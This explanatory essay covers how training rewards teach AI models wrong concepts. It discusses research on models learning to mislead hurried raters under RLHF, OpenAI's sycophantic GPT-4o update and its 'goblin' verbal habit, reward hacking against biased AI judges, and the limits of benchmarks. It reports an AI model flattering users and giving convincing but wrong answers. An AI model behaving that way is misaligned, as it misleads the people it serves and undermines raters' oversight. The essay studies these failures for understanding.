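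In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) propose modeling what raters believe they have seen. Their main example is a simulated robot hand from 2017 that was supposed to grasp a ball. Raters watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. If a developer knows that a rater believed the hand was holding the ball, they can correctly treat the approval as evidence that grasping is good, and reward grasping in training instead of the position that fooled the rater.

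Knowing the rater's beliefs may not be enough. In the software example, a developer who knows about the 90% still can't choose between A and B. Suppose the rater also sees some logs with a section missing and believes that half of these come from real repairs. Under A, such a log is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 0 points, but under B it is worth 8. The rater's feedback on these logs would let the developer choose between A and B.

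Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when the ambiguity disappears in this way. They assume that raters value behaviour by adding up the values of its features. A model is then complete if linear combinations of the rater's beliefs about all the observations cover every combination of features that can occur.

Developers can't list all the features that a person cares about, so Lang and Forré also give a weaker condition. A substitute model "covers" the true one if it can represent every set of values and every pattern of feedback that the true one allows. If the substitute is also complete, it leads to the right values. The two requirements may conflict, since a richer model is more likely to cover the rater's real beliefs but needs more varied observations to be complete. Lang and Forré suggest building such models from the internal features of large AI models, but their results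 are theoretical.

### Answers that persuade without being right

In their main experiment, Wen and colleagues trained language models on a signal that imitates hurried human approval. Raters judged the models' programs and their answers to questions about long passages, both before and after training. They had three minutes for each reading question. After training, raters approved more of the models' answers, but the answers' accuracy barely changed. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on programming.

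In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll dispute the earlier paper's evidence. They found from the code that the reward models for the reading task never received the story. The language model received only a shortened version, which in roughly 86% to 88% of cases lacked the information needed to answer. The language model could seldom work out the right answer, and the reward models couldn't recognise one, so training could reward little except a convincing argument.

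Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the two reading experiments with the full stories, a newer language model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text explains much of the failure to learn, but perhaps not the whole original result. They didn't repeat any of the human evaluations or the programming experiment, where the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

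Wen and colleagues defend their design in a reply published with another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?* They say that shortened inputs are common outside the largest companies, and that withholding the story mimics the situation of raters who have no time to check a long document. The original paper did not explain this choice and presented the training as standard practice.

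The reading results are therefore weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. They are better evidence for the narrower claim that training can reward how convincing an answer looks when neither a rater nor a reward model can check it, which also fits the software example. Chandna and colleagues write that the general risk has already appeared in products optimized on feedback from users, rather than from the hired raters used in most RLHF. The 2025 update to GPT-4o is a well-documented case.

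## Two cases in ChatGPT: flattery and goblins

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and withdrew the update within a week. A year later, the company explained why its models had begun to mention goblins in answers on unrelated subjects. OpenAI traced both habits largely to rewards that favoured something besides the quality it wanted.

### A reward for what users liked

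The update changed GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains updates by supervised fine-tuning and then by reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score each response for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like it. The April update combined several changes, including changes to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies.

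A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, so the new signal was informative. A thumbs-up is more ambiguous, because users may click it when a reply helps them or when it flatters them. Approval is a poor measure of quality when a user has a bad idea. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), an investigation for The New York Times, describes a user who jokingly proposed opening a cafe that served soggy cereal and was told by ChatGPT that the idea had potential.

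OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Suppose the primary reward gives an honest reply about the cafe 0.8 and a flattering one 0.4, while the thumbs reward gives them 0.3 and 0.9. If the thumbs reward has a share w of the total weight, the scores are

honest: 0.8 − 0.5 × w

flattering: 0.4 + 0.5 × w.

The flattering reply comes out ahead once w is above 0.4. If w starts at zero and two changes each add 0.25, either change alone would leave the honest reply ahead, but both together would raise w to 0.5 and put the flattering reply ahead. These numbers are invented, but they show how changes that look harmless one at a time can together reverse what the model learns.

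Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, infers that OpenAI trained a separate reward model to predict users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from single responses, and that the language model could easily over-optimize against it. He suspects that people mostly click thumbs-down in frustration, while thumbs-up may go to replies that merely keep them engaged. He also quotes the AI researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and rates the reply. In ChatGPT, every thumbs rating comes from the person who wrote the prompt. Schulman's explanation fits the human comparisons described earlier, in which Chatbot Arena's users, who also rated replies to their own prompts, showed the strongest preference for agreement with invalid claims about morals or relationships.

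### Why OpenAI released the update

OpenAI checked the update in several ways before release. These included offline evaluations, which score a model on prepared questions, and an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their behaviour with everyone else's.

| Check | What it covered | What it indicated |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good results |
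| A/B test | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like the update |
| Expert testers | Impressions from using the model | Some found its behaviour slightly off |

None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. The A/B test also relied partly on thumbs ratings, the same kind of feedback as the new reward, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well on it. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on the testers' impressions. It released the update and now calls that decision wrong.

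Hill and Valentino-DeVries, whose newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, describe a clearer warning. Four employees told the paper that users preferred the version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to validate users and prolong conversations. Three employees said this team created a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. OpenAI says staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but that it "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing. Both accounts could be true if the discussion stayed outside the formal tests, but the employees' account makes it harder to excuse the release as an oversight.

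The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained at once, and by Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

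The restored version, a March release known as GG, was also sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept it because it had improved at mathematics, science and coding. They also report that in March, before HH was released, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, received puzzling emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had. The reward added in April therefore can't explain all of the flattery. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes thumbs ratings as one of the signals the company uses to teach its models, so earlier versions may have learned from those ratings in some other way.

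GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August, was less validating. The newspaper found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including three who died. These cases show how serious the possible harm was, but they don't measure the effect of the April update, which was available for only a few days.

### A reward for playful style

In the goblin case, the wrong concept began with "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users can choose. Each personality has its own system prompt. Under the Nerdy prompt, the model was to act as a playful, wise mentor who used humour to undercut pretension. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI used a reward to encourage this style and applied it only to responses written under that prompt.

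According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so staff began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the model mention goblins and gremlins a few times asked them to include those words. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases did not seem alarming.

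In March 2026, staff and users noticed a larger increase with GPT-5.4. OpenAI found that the Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT (66.7 / 2.5 divided by 33.3 / 97.5).

Staff then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare responses to the same training tasks with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The Nerdy reward scored the responses containing either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets they audited. That percentage doesn't measure how much higher the scores were.

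This explained the goblins under the Nerdy prompt but not those elsewhere. Staff tracked the words during training and found that their use rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. The intended concept was "be playful in this way when the user has chosen Nerdy", but the model couldn't learn the "when" condition from the reward, which was applied only to responses with the prompt.

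OpenAI also describes a loop that could have spread the habit further. Training rewards playful responses, some of which contain creature words, so the model uses those words more often. OpenAI then uses some of the model's responses for supervised fine-tuning, which makes the model still more likely to use the words. As with self-labelling, the model learns to imitate its own output. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for its next model, GPT-5.5, and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". On further investigation, it identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics too, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

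OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and goblin mentions fell in GPT-5.4. The company also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before it found the cause. OpenAI never released GPT-5.5 with the Nerdy personality, yet the model mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did without it. For Codex, OpenAI added an instruction not to mention such creatures unless clearly relevant. PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from* objects that the instruction leaves the root cause in place. That is true of GPT-5.5, but removing the reward and filtering the data could prevent the habit in later models.

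### Where the word came from and why it spread

OpenAI argues that a broad internet trend would have spread the goblins more evenly across ChatGPT. In *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, the blogger andreea replies that internet culture could still have provided the vocabulary.

Ace Linguist's *The Gremlins and Goblins in ChatGPT* (2026) reports "gremlin" in the author's chats from November 2024 and "goblin" from March 2025. OpenAI was still planning to let users choose between personalities at the end of April 2025, so a reward for the Nerdy personality is unlikely to have introduced the words. Ace Linguist suggests that they came from Tumblr and Reddit, where people jokingly call themselves goblins or gremlins. A commenter in *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, an online discussion from March 2026, points instead to engineers' phrases such as "gremlins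 in the machine". One person's chats can't show how common the words were, but they are consistent with the model already using them occasionally in casual conversation and the reward then making them frequent.

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested when such a habit spreads. They fine-tuned small language models on responses that always included "goblin", using a different system prompt for each model. They then compared how often each model used the word under its training prompt and under other prompts. After training under a playful persona, the gap was about 62 percentage points, so the habit mostly stayed under that persona. After training under "You are a helpful assistant", one model used the word in 56.0% of responses under that prompt and 39.4% under others, a gap of only 16.6 points.

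Earlier training also affected the gap. When the researchers first taught a model the goblin habit without any system prompt, then trained it further under other personas, the average gap fell from 63.5 points to 4.8. This was partly because the first stage had already taught the model to use the word across prompts, but Zhao and colleagues report that the second stage then increased its use about equally across prompts.

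Reused responses could have had the same effect at OpenAI if some of them entered the fine-tuning data without the Nerdy prompt. They would have taught the habit to the model's default personality, and the effects of later rewards under the Nerdy prompt would then have spread more easily. The experiment used supervised fine-tuning on models far smaller than OpenAI's, so it can't show how much of the spread came from reused data and how much from reinforcement learning.

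### The two errors compared

| | Flattery | Goblins |
|---|---|---|
| Intended concept | A good reply helps the user | A Nerdy reply is playful |
| Wrong concept | A good reply pleases the user | A playful reply mentions creatures |
| How long it lasted | Less than a week for the April update, though the versions before and after it were also sycophantic | At least five months, from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 |
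| Who noticed first | Expert testers, before release | Users who complained of overfamiliarity, and a safety researcher |
| What OpenAI did | Changed the system prompt, then restored an earlier model | Retired Nerdy, removed the reward, filtered the data and added an instruction |

In both cases the error started in the reward, and the language model learned it from there. The thumbs reward may have predicted users' clicks accurately, in which case OpenAI's mistake was to give clicks so much weight as a measure of quality. The Nerdy reward seems to have misjudged the quality it was supposed to measure. Removing a faulty reward prevents further damage but doesn't undo what the model has already learned from it. OpenAI could end the worst of the flattery quickly because it still had an earlier model to restore, but text mentioning goblins had already entered the training data for the next model.

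HH's flattery was more harmful than the goblins and easier to notice in use. It appeared suddenly and in many conversations, while a single "little goblin" could seem charming. But once staff suspected a problem with goblins, they could count the mentions with a simple search. Unearned praise is harder to count this way because it has no fixed vocabulary.

### Is a verbal habit a concept?

Training may have made "goblin" more probable without giving the model any rule about what makes a reply playful. Similarly, a person can say "like" in every sentence without having a false belief about the word.

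The objection is weaker for the Nerdy reward, which did sort responses into better and worse. In Northeastern Global News' *ChatGPT has a goblin problem* (2026), the computer scientist Christoph Riedl says that OpenAI may have a rich understanding of "nerdy" while a model optimizes for it in a very narrow way. But the audit doesn't prove that the reward responded to the creature words themselves. Responses that mentioned goblins may also have been more playful in other ways and deserved their higher scores. A better test would replace "goblin" with a plain word in otherwise identical responses and see whether the scores fell, but OpenAI doesn't report doing this. DeGrave and colleagues ran this kind of test when they swapped the markers on chest X-rays.

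The best evidence for the language model is how the habit varied with style. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, goblin mentions rose about fortyfold (3,881.4%) under the Nerdy personality. PC Gamer reports increases of 737% under Quirky, 265% under Friendly and 64% under the default personality, with declines under Efficient and Professional. If the word had simply become more probable everywhere, mentions should have risen under those last two as well. The model seems to have associated creatures with informal, playful writing, and such an association is more like a concept than a tic is. But a system prompt that asks for brevity may leave little room for metaphors, so these figures don't rule out a simple habit.

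Of the two cases, the flattery better fits the definition of a wrong concept, because "please the user" gives the intended answer in most conversations and fails when the user is mistaken. GPT-4o could have represented the cafe idea as a poor one and still praised it, since its training had rewarded praise. Changing the system prompt reduced the flattery before OpenAI replaced the model, which suggests that GPT-4o could still give more balanced replies when instructed to.

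### How far to trust OpenAI's explanations

Only OpenAI has the reward scores, training data and complete conversation logs, so outsiders can't check most of its figures, but they can check some of the events. Users documented the flattery publicly, and Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* reports that the Codex instruction appeared on GitHub, a site for sharing code, days before OpenAI explained it. Gizmodo also reports that some people suspected a publicity stunt, which Nick Pash, who works on Codex, denied.

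The causal explanation is weaker for the flattery than for the goblins. OpenAI calls it an early assessment and doesn't report training the same update without the thumbs reward to see whether the flattery disappeared. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also report that teams inside the company blamed the weight given to conversations that users liked, but they are describing the company's own investigation rather than a separate one.

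For the goblins, OpenAI measured the reward directly and tracked the words through training. Outside research also makes the mechanism more credible. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers deliberately biased an AI judge towards certain words and trained models on its scores. The biased scores kept rising while those from an unbiased judge levelled off or fell. OpenAI has less evidence on how the habit reached GPT-5.5. That model started training before anyone had found the cause, so the Nerdy reward may have affected it directly as well as through the reused responses. OpenAI doesn't separate the two routes.

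Neither explanation shows whether OpenAI wanted a flattering model. Lambert reports that some respected people in AI think OpenAI made GPT-4o flattering on purpose. He disagrees, and says that the people who train chatbots' behaviour aren't trying to make users return more often. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that by April 2025 how often users returned had become an important measure for the ChatGPT product team, and HH did well on it. So OpenAI could have chosen a flattering model for release even if nobody had set out to train one.

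## Why ordinary evaluation misses the error

The GPT-4o update generally did well on OpenAI's formal tests, even though it flattered users. Ordinary tests often miss a wrong concept, and choosing the wrong tests is only one reason.

The standard test of a trained model uses held-out examples, which the developer set aside from the same source as the training data. This test shows whether the model has merely memorized its training examples. But examples from the same source usually contain the same spurious pattern.

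### A test that shares the pattern

Suppose the teacher collects another 100 photographs the same way, and 95 of them again show a bird against its usual background. The table compares a learner that follows the background rule with one that has the intended concept but makes random errors on 7% of photographs.

| | Share of the test | Background rule | Intended concept, with slips |
|---|---|---|---|
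| Ordinary photographs | 95% | 100% | 93% |
| Disagreement cases | 5% | 0% | 93% |
| Average accuracy | | 95% | 93% |
| Worst-group accuracy | | 0% | 93% |

Average accuracy weights each group by its size, so a learner who gets 100% on 95% of the cases and 0% on the other 5% scores 95%. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the learner does worst, which here is 0%. A teacher who goes by the average will pick the learner with the wrong concept whenever disagreement cases make up less than 7% of the test.

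Standard training minimises the average loss, which gives a rare group little weight. Ye and colleagues note that this training can leave a high error rate in the worst group. In the experiment on photographs of celebrities, the average hid the network's poor performance on blond men. Calculating worst-group accuracy requires a record of which group each image belongs to, and people seldom make one unless they already suspect a problem.

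Sometimes a model needs the spurious feature to get the best score. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, cite a network that relied heavily on surgical ink to diagnose skin lesions. Doctors had drawn the ink around lesions they thought were cancerous, perhaps using information that wasn't in the image. A network that ignored the ink would therefore do worse on held-out images. But the ink would probably be missing when the network is later used to help doctors reach that judgement.

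### Rare cases and sampling error

Suppose disagreement cases make up only 1% of a 500-item test. A learner that fails all five of them loses one percentage point. The standard error, which measures how much a score typically varies from one random set of items to another, is

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 500) ≈ 0.0097

at 95% accuracy, or about one point. The failure therefore costs no more than an ordinary run of bad luck. The number of disagreement cases also varies, and about one such test in eight would contain two or fewer. For a one-point loss to equal two standard errors, the test would need about 1,900 items, and the score still wouldn't show where the point had gone.

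A test containing only disagreement cases can be far smaller. Suppose a learner with the intended concept gets 95% of them right. The table gives the smallest test that would wrongly fail this learner at most 1% of the time and detect the faulty learner at least 90% of the time.

| Faulty learner's accuracy on disagreement cases | Targeted items needed | Errors that count as failure | Random items containing as many disagreement cases, on average |
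|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 2 | 200 |
| 25% | 6 | 3 | 600 |
| 50% | 9 | 3 | 900 |
| 75% | 35 | 6 | 3,500 |

Even the 500-item test usually contains enough evidence to reveal a complete failure, because a learner with the intended concept would get all five disagreement cases wrong only about once in 3 million tests. This evidence is hard to see in the overall score, which averages those five answers with the other 495.

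Partial failures in small groups are harder to establish. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a network that classifies skin conditions and compared their accuracy on patients with different skin types. For one type, with only 109 images out of about 4,100, they couldn't distinguish the variation between versions from sampling noise. For another, with 798 images, the variation seemed more systematic.

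### Graders who make the same mistakes

A test can also have wrong labels. Let q be the share of cases where the background rule and the intended concept disagree and the grader follows the background, out of all cases where they disagree. On the 100 new photographs, the background rule scores 95 + 5q and the intended concept scores 100 − 5q. They tie at 97.5 when q is one half. When q is 1, the background rule scores 100 and the intended concept scores 95. A larger test measures both scores more precisely but doesn't change which is higher.

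Developers can create this problem by splitting one collection of human votes into training and test sets. In Chatbot Arena, for example, users tended to favour replies that agreed with their invalid claims about morals or relationships. A reward model that learned this preference would match more of the test votes than one that didn't.

Agreement between graders is weak protection against this error. The students who judged AI-written programs agreed with each other more closely than they agreed with the truth. Agreement can also make people more confident than they should be. Martí (2021), in *Certainty and the Source of Misinformed Beliefs*, cites research in which people became more certain of an opinion when they heard that others shared it, even if the opinion was inaccurate.

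AI judges can share errors too. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a widely used test of reward models that includes questions about factual accuracy. They had GPT-4o sort answers into accurate and inaccurate, asked Claude Sonnet 3.7 to check, and discarded the roughly 30% of items on which the two disagreed. They also checked some examples by hand. Discarding disagreements removes only the mistakes that one judge makes alone. Suppose each judge is wrong on 10% of items. About 1.2% of the remaining labels will be wrong if the judges' errors are independent, 5.6% if half of each judge's errors are shared, and 10% if all are shared.

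The same work contains evidence that related models have similar preferences. Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model. Malik and colleagues had many reward models rank eight language models' responses to 977 prompts. Reward models tended to rank responses from the language model they were built from, or its close relatives, higher than other reward models did. The effect was small but statistically significant, and it remained among reward models trained on the same data.

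*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI judges choose the right response for the right reason. In its example, a user is upset about a presentation that went badly. One reply is better because it is more sympathetic, but the judge prefers it because it has bullet points. The verdict is correct, so an ordinary accuracy test gives the judge full credit.

To measure how often this happens, Lai and colleagues had Gemini-3-Pro write reference reasons, or compile them from human reviews, and then decide whether each judge's reasons matched them. Gemini-3-Pro did best on all three benchmarks, with mismatched reasons for 1.6% to 5.6% of its correct verdicts. GPT-5 in its reasoning mode came second, with 3.4% to 11.7%. The researchers checked Gemini's decisions against human annotators, and the good result for GPT-5, another company's model, suggests that the reference reasons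 don't just reflect Gemini's own habits. Still, part of Gemini's lead may come from being compared with reasons it wrote itself.

### People who use the same word differently

Graders may also agree on ordinary cases while holding different concepts. Martí, Wu and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* with 1,799 people. Half answered questions about animals and half about American politicians. Each person had one target, such as "finch", and chose which of two other animals or politicians, such as a whale or a penguin, was more similar to it. They did this for 36 pairs, answered every question twice, and guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with them.

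People gave the same answer to a repeated question 88% of the time, but two people agreed only about half the time. The researchers used a statistical model to group people with similar patterns of answers, allowing for each person's inconsistency. With about 100 people per word, this gave 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. The chance that two random people shared a group ranged from about 14% to 70% for animals and from 13% to 33% for politicians.

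Most participants didn't realise this. They typically expected about two-thirds of others to agree with them, whether the true figure was close to zero or close to 80%. Their guesses rose only for the questions with the most agreement.

In a second experiment, 1,000 people said whether adjectives applied to an animal or politician. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and don't have feathers, but they disagreed about whether seals are graceful. On a test that covered only slipperiness and feathers, everyone would seem to have the same concept of a seal.

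These differences aren't necessarily errors, because there is no correct answer to whether a seal is graceful. Some may arise because two people with the same idea of a seal mean different things by "graceful". The experiments didn't involve people rating AI responses. But raters told to choose the more "helpful" reply could have the same problem, and neither they nor the developer would notice if the test contained mostly easy comparisons.

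### Models with equal scores

Training data usually fit several rules, so even two models trained by the same procedure can get equal test scores and behave differently on other kinds of data. Training usually starts from random parameters and uses the examples in random order. A number called the seed determines these random choices, and changing it can change which rule a model learns.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image network, ResNet-50, changing only the random seed. On the standard ImageNet test, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the standard test was a poor predictor of its score on the pixelated images.

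"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" describes an experiment with BERT, an early language model. The researchers pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to work out what a pronoun refers to. The resulting models all scored between 96.0% and 96.5%, but they varied considerably in how much they relied on stereotypes about men's and women's jobs.

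Such variation shows that the data left the choice of rule open. Agreement among the copies doesn't show that the rule is right, because a strong bias can lead all of them to the same wrong concept. In the earlier experiment with digits and vehicles, four different image networks all relied on the digits.

Recent language models also vary with the seed. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word probabilities of models trained with different seeds. The models became more alike early in training, then diverged, then slowly became more alike again. Larger models went through these stages faster, and smaller ones never completed the last. Agreement was more reliable for frequent words than for rare ones, so an average over ordinary text, where frequent words dominate, would understate the differences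 on rare words. But the study measured only predictions, which can differ even when the models' concepts don't.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a large language model that researchers fine-tuned three times with different seeds. All three versions reasoned entirely in Greek, and their reasoning averaged between 132 and 152 words. But the share of responses that lacked the required answer line ranged from 3% to 41%. Checks of language and length would have missed this difference, although an accuracy test would have shown that the runs differed, because their accuracy also varied.

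Reward models vary in the same way. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models on the same preference data, using the same fixed language model and training only the final part that produces the score. The ten models still gave substantially different scores to the same responses, and adding a constant to each model's scores would not remove the differences.

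### What a reward model's score predicts

Developers usually measure a reward model's accuracy by how often it scores the better response highest, but they want to know how a language model will behave after training against it.

A reward model's accuracy on a benchmark can differ from its accuracy during training because benchmark responses usually come from other models. As *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out, during training the reward model scores only responses written by the language model being trained. These may be quite different from the benchmark's responses, and they change as training proceeds.

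Training can also make an error common even if it is rare on a benchmark. Suppose that 1% of a model's replies are flattering and wrong, and that the reward model gives them its highest score. If a developer generates 16 replies to each prompt and keeps the highest-scoring one, the chance of keeping a flattering one is 15% (1 − 0.99¹⁶). With 100 replies it is 63%. Reinforcement learning can increase the share of flattering replies further, because each reward makes similar replies more common in the next round.

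RewardBench 2 contains 1,865 prompts, most with one correct response and three wrong ones. Malik and colleagues compared 113 reward models' scores on it with how well the models chose the best of 16 responses. The correlation was 0.87, so the benchmark scores predict performance on this task well.

They then used 17 reward models to train a language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before this training. The table shows four of the 17 reward models.

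| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Choosing the best of 16 | Trained model's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built from Llama Instruct | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Built from a Tulu model | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Built from a Tulu model, trained for longer at a high learning rate | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Built from a Tulu model, trained on reversed preferences | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score barely improved the language model, while one that scored 23 points lower improved it by six points. Without the three reward models trained on reversed preferences, the correlation between benchmark score and final result across the other 14 is about −0.7. Most of this negative correlation comes from five reward models that didn't match the training setup. Three were built from Llama Instruct instead of a Tulu model, although both descend from the same base model, and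 two were trained on a different set of prompts. The other nine produced almost equally good results regardless of their benchmark scores. Very low scores still reliably predicted poor results.

Other studies have found weak relationships. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the best reward models, scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with results after training. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) gives correlations for choosing the best of several responses. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), Shang, Strauss and colleagues trained four small language models against each of 13 reward models.

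| Source | Measure of the reward model | Outcome | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | RewardBench 2 | Choosing the best of 16 responses | 0.87 |
| *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* | RewardBench | Choosing the best response | −0.4 to 0.4 |
| *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* | RMB, another benchmark | Choosing the best response | 0 to 0.7 |
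| Shang and colleagues | Accuracy on the training prompts | Improvement after reinforcement learning | Below 0.4, sometimes negative |
| Lai and colleagues | Accuracy on three benchmarks | Performance after reinforcement learning | 0.22 to 0.38 |

Shang and colleagues explain the weak link by showing that reward errors differ in their effects, while ordinary accuracy counts them all equally. A wrong score for a response that the language model almost never writes has little effect. Scoring a mediocre response too low can even help, because a model that often gives such responses might otherwise settle on them and stop improving.

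An alternative measure ignores a wrong ranking if every inferior response scores below the language model's current average. It usually predicted the results better, but the correlation still didn't reach 0.4. RewardBench 2 predicted the results less well than accuracy on the training prompts did. The main experiments used another reward model to measure true quality. That model could have errors of its own, though results were similar when a GPT model judged the responses.

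Lai and colleagues directly compare two judges with nearly equal accuracy. Each cell lists the figure for Qwen3-14B first, then the one for RRM-32B.

| Benchmark | Correct verdicts | Correct verdicts with mismatched reasons |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1%, 74.7% | 40.0%, 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 87.9%, 88.5% | 20.1%, 36.7% |
| PPE-Preference | 65.2%, 65.1% | 36.9%, 62.4% |

Rewards rose steadily when the same language model was trained with either judge. The model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests, but the other model's quality collapsed.

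The share of a judge's verdicts with both the right answer and matching reasons correlated with later performance at 0.92 or more, but only a handful of judges were tested. In one exception, Qwen3-14B was trained to give correct verdicts without any check on its reasons. Its mismatch rate on HelpSteer3 rose from 40.0% to 46.9%, yet the language model it trained did slightly better (59.4 against 59.1). A judge's written reasons may also differ from what determined its verdict.

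Accuracy tests also tend to miss preferences between equally good responses. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) reports that the best reward models reach 94% on the original RewardBench and 84% on RewardBench 2, but that leading models often score equally good answers differently. A language model can learn to exploit these differences. RewardBench 2 includes ties, such as "red" and "green" as answers to a request for a colour of the rainbow, but they determine only a sixth of the total score. Tests that change a response's style without changing its meaning detect such errors more directly, and 21 of the 26 reward models in *Reward Auditor* (2025) failed them.

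### When a better score does mean a better model

Ordinary test scores are still useful. When models differ widely in ability, the one with the higher score usually does better on unfamiliar examples too. D'Amour and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with BiT, a larger network pretrained on far more images. ObjectNet, in the last row, shows familiar objects in unusual settings and positions.

| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
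|---|---|---|
| Standard ImageNet | 75.9% | 86.2% |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% | 55.5% |
| Very low contrast | 9.1% | 46.2% |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 51.5% |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 72.3% |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 52.0% |

BiT did better on every test, and D'Amour and colleagues cite several studies in which larger models trained on more data improved on both familiar and unfamiliar images. Lai and colleagues also found that more capable judges generally gave mismatched reasons less often.

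The relationship weakened among copies of the same network. The correlation between ObjectNet and standard scores was 0.22 for ResNet-50, which could be chance, and 0.47 for BiT. This is partly because the copies' standard scores were almost identical, so they could predict little. Developers choosing between finished versions of one model often have standard scores that are similarly close.

Average accuracy can also rise while accuracy on disagreement cases falls, if a model gets better at using the spurious feature. Suppose a network that follows the background rule misreads the background in 10% of photographs. It gets 90% of ordinary photographs right, and 10% of disagreement cases right by accident, for an average of 86%. If further training removes those misreadings, its average rises to 95% and its accuracy on disagreement cases falls to zero.

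A good score on unfamiliar examples isn't conclusive either. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) warns that a model may do well on them by accident when the training data fit several rules. For instance, if the new photographs all came from a coast where land birds rarely fly over water, the background rule would do even better than on the original test.

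## Tests and corrections that separate the two concepts

A wrong concept is hard to see in an average score because ordinary examples outnumber those on which the right and wrong concepts give different answers. A tester can make more of these examples, but first needs some idea of which spurious feature the learner may be using.

### Changing only the background

In a counterfactual test, the tester changes only the suspected feature and checks whether the learner's answer changes. For the bird photographs, the tester cuts out each bird and pastes it onto the opposite kind of background, which leaves the right answer the same. All 100 photographs now help to identify the learner's rule, including the 95 that originally fitted both rules.

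| Learner | Answers that change after the swap |
|---|---|
| Follows the background | 100 of 100 |
| Has the intended concept | 0 |
| Has the intended concept but slips on 5% of photographs | About 10, in no particular pattern |
| Uses both, with the bird counting twice as much | 0 |
| Calls every bird a seabird | 0 |

The fourth learner shows why a tester should also record the learner's confidence in each answer. Suppose the bird adds 2 to the learner's score for the right answer, and the background adds 1 if it matches the bird and subtracts 1 if it doesn't. Swapping a matching background for a mismatched one lowers the score from 3 to 1 and the probability of the right answer from 95% to 73%. The answer stays the same, but the drop in confidence shows that the learner uses the background.

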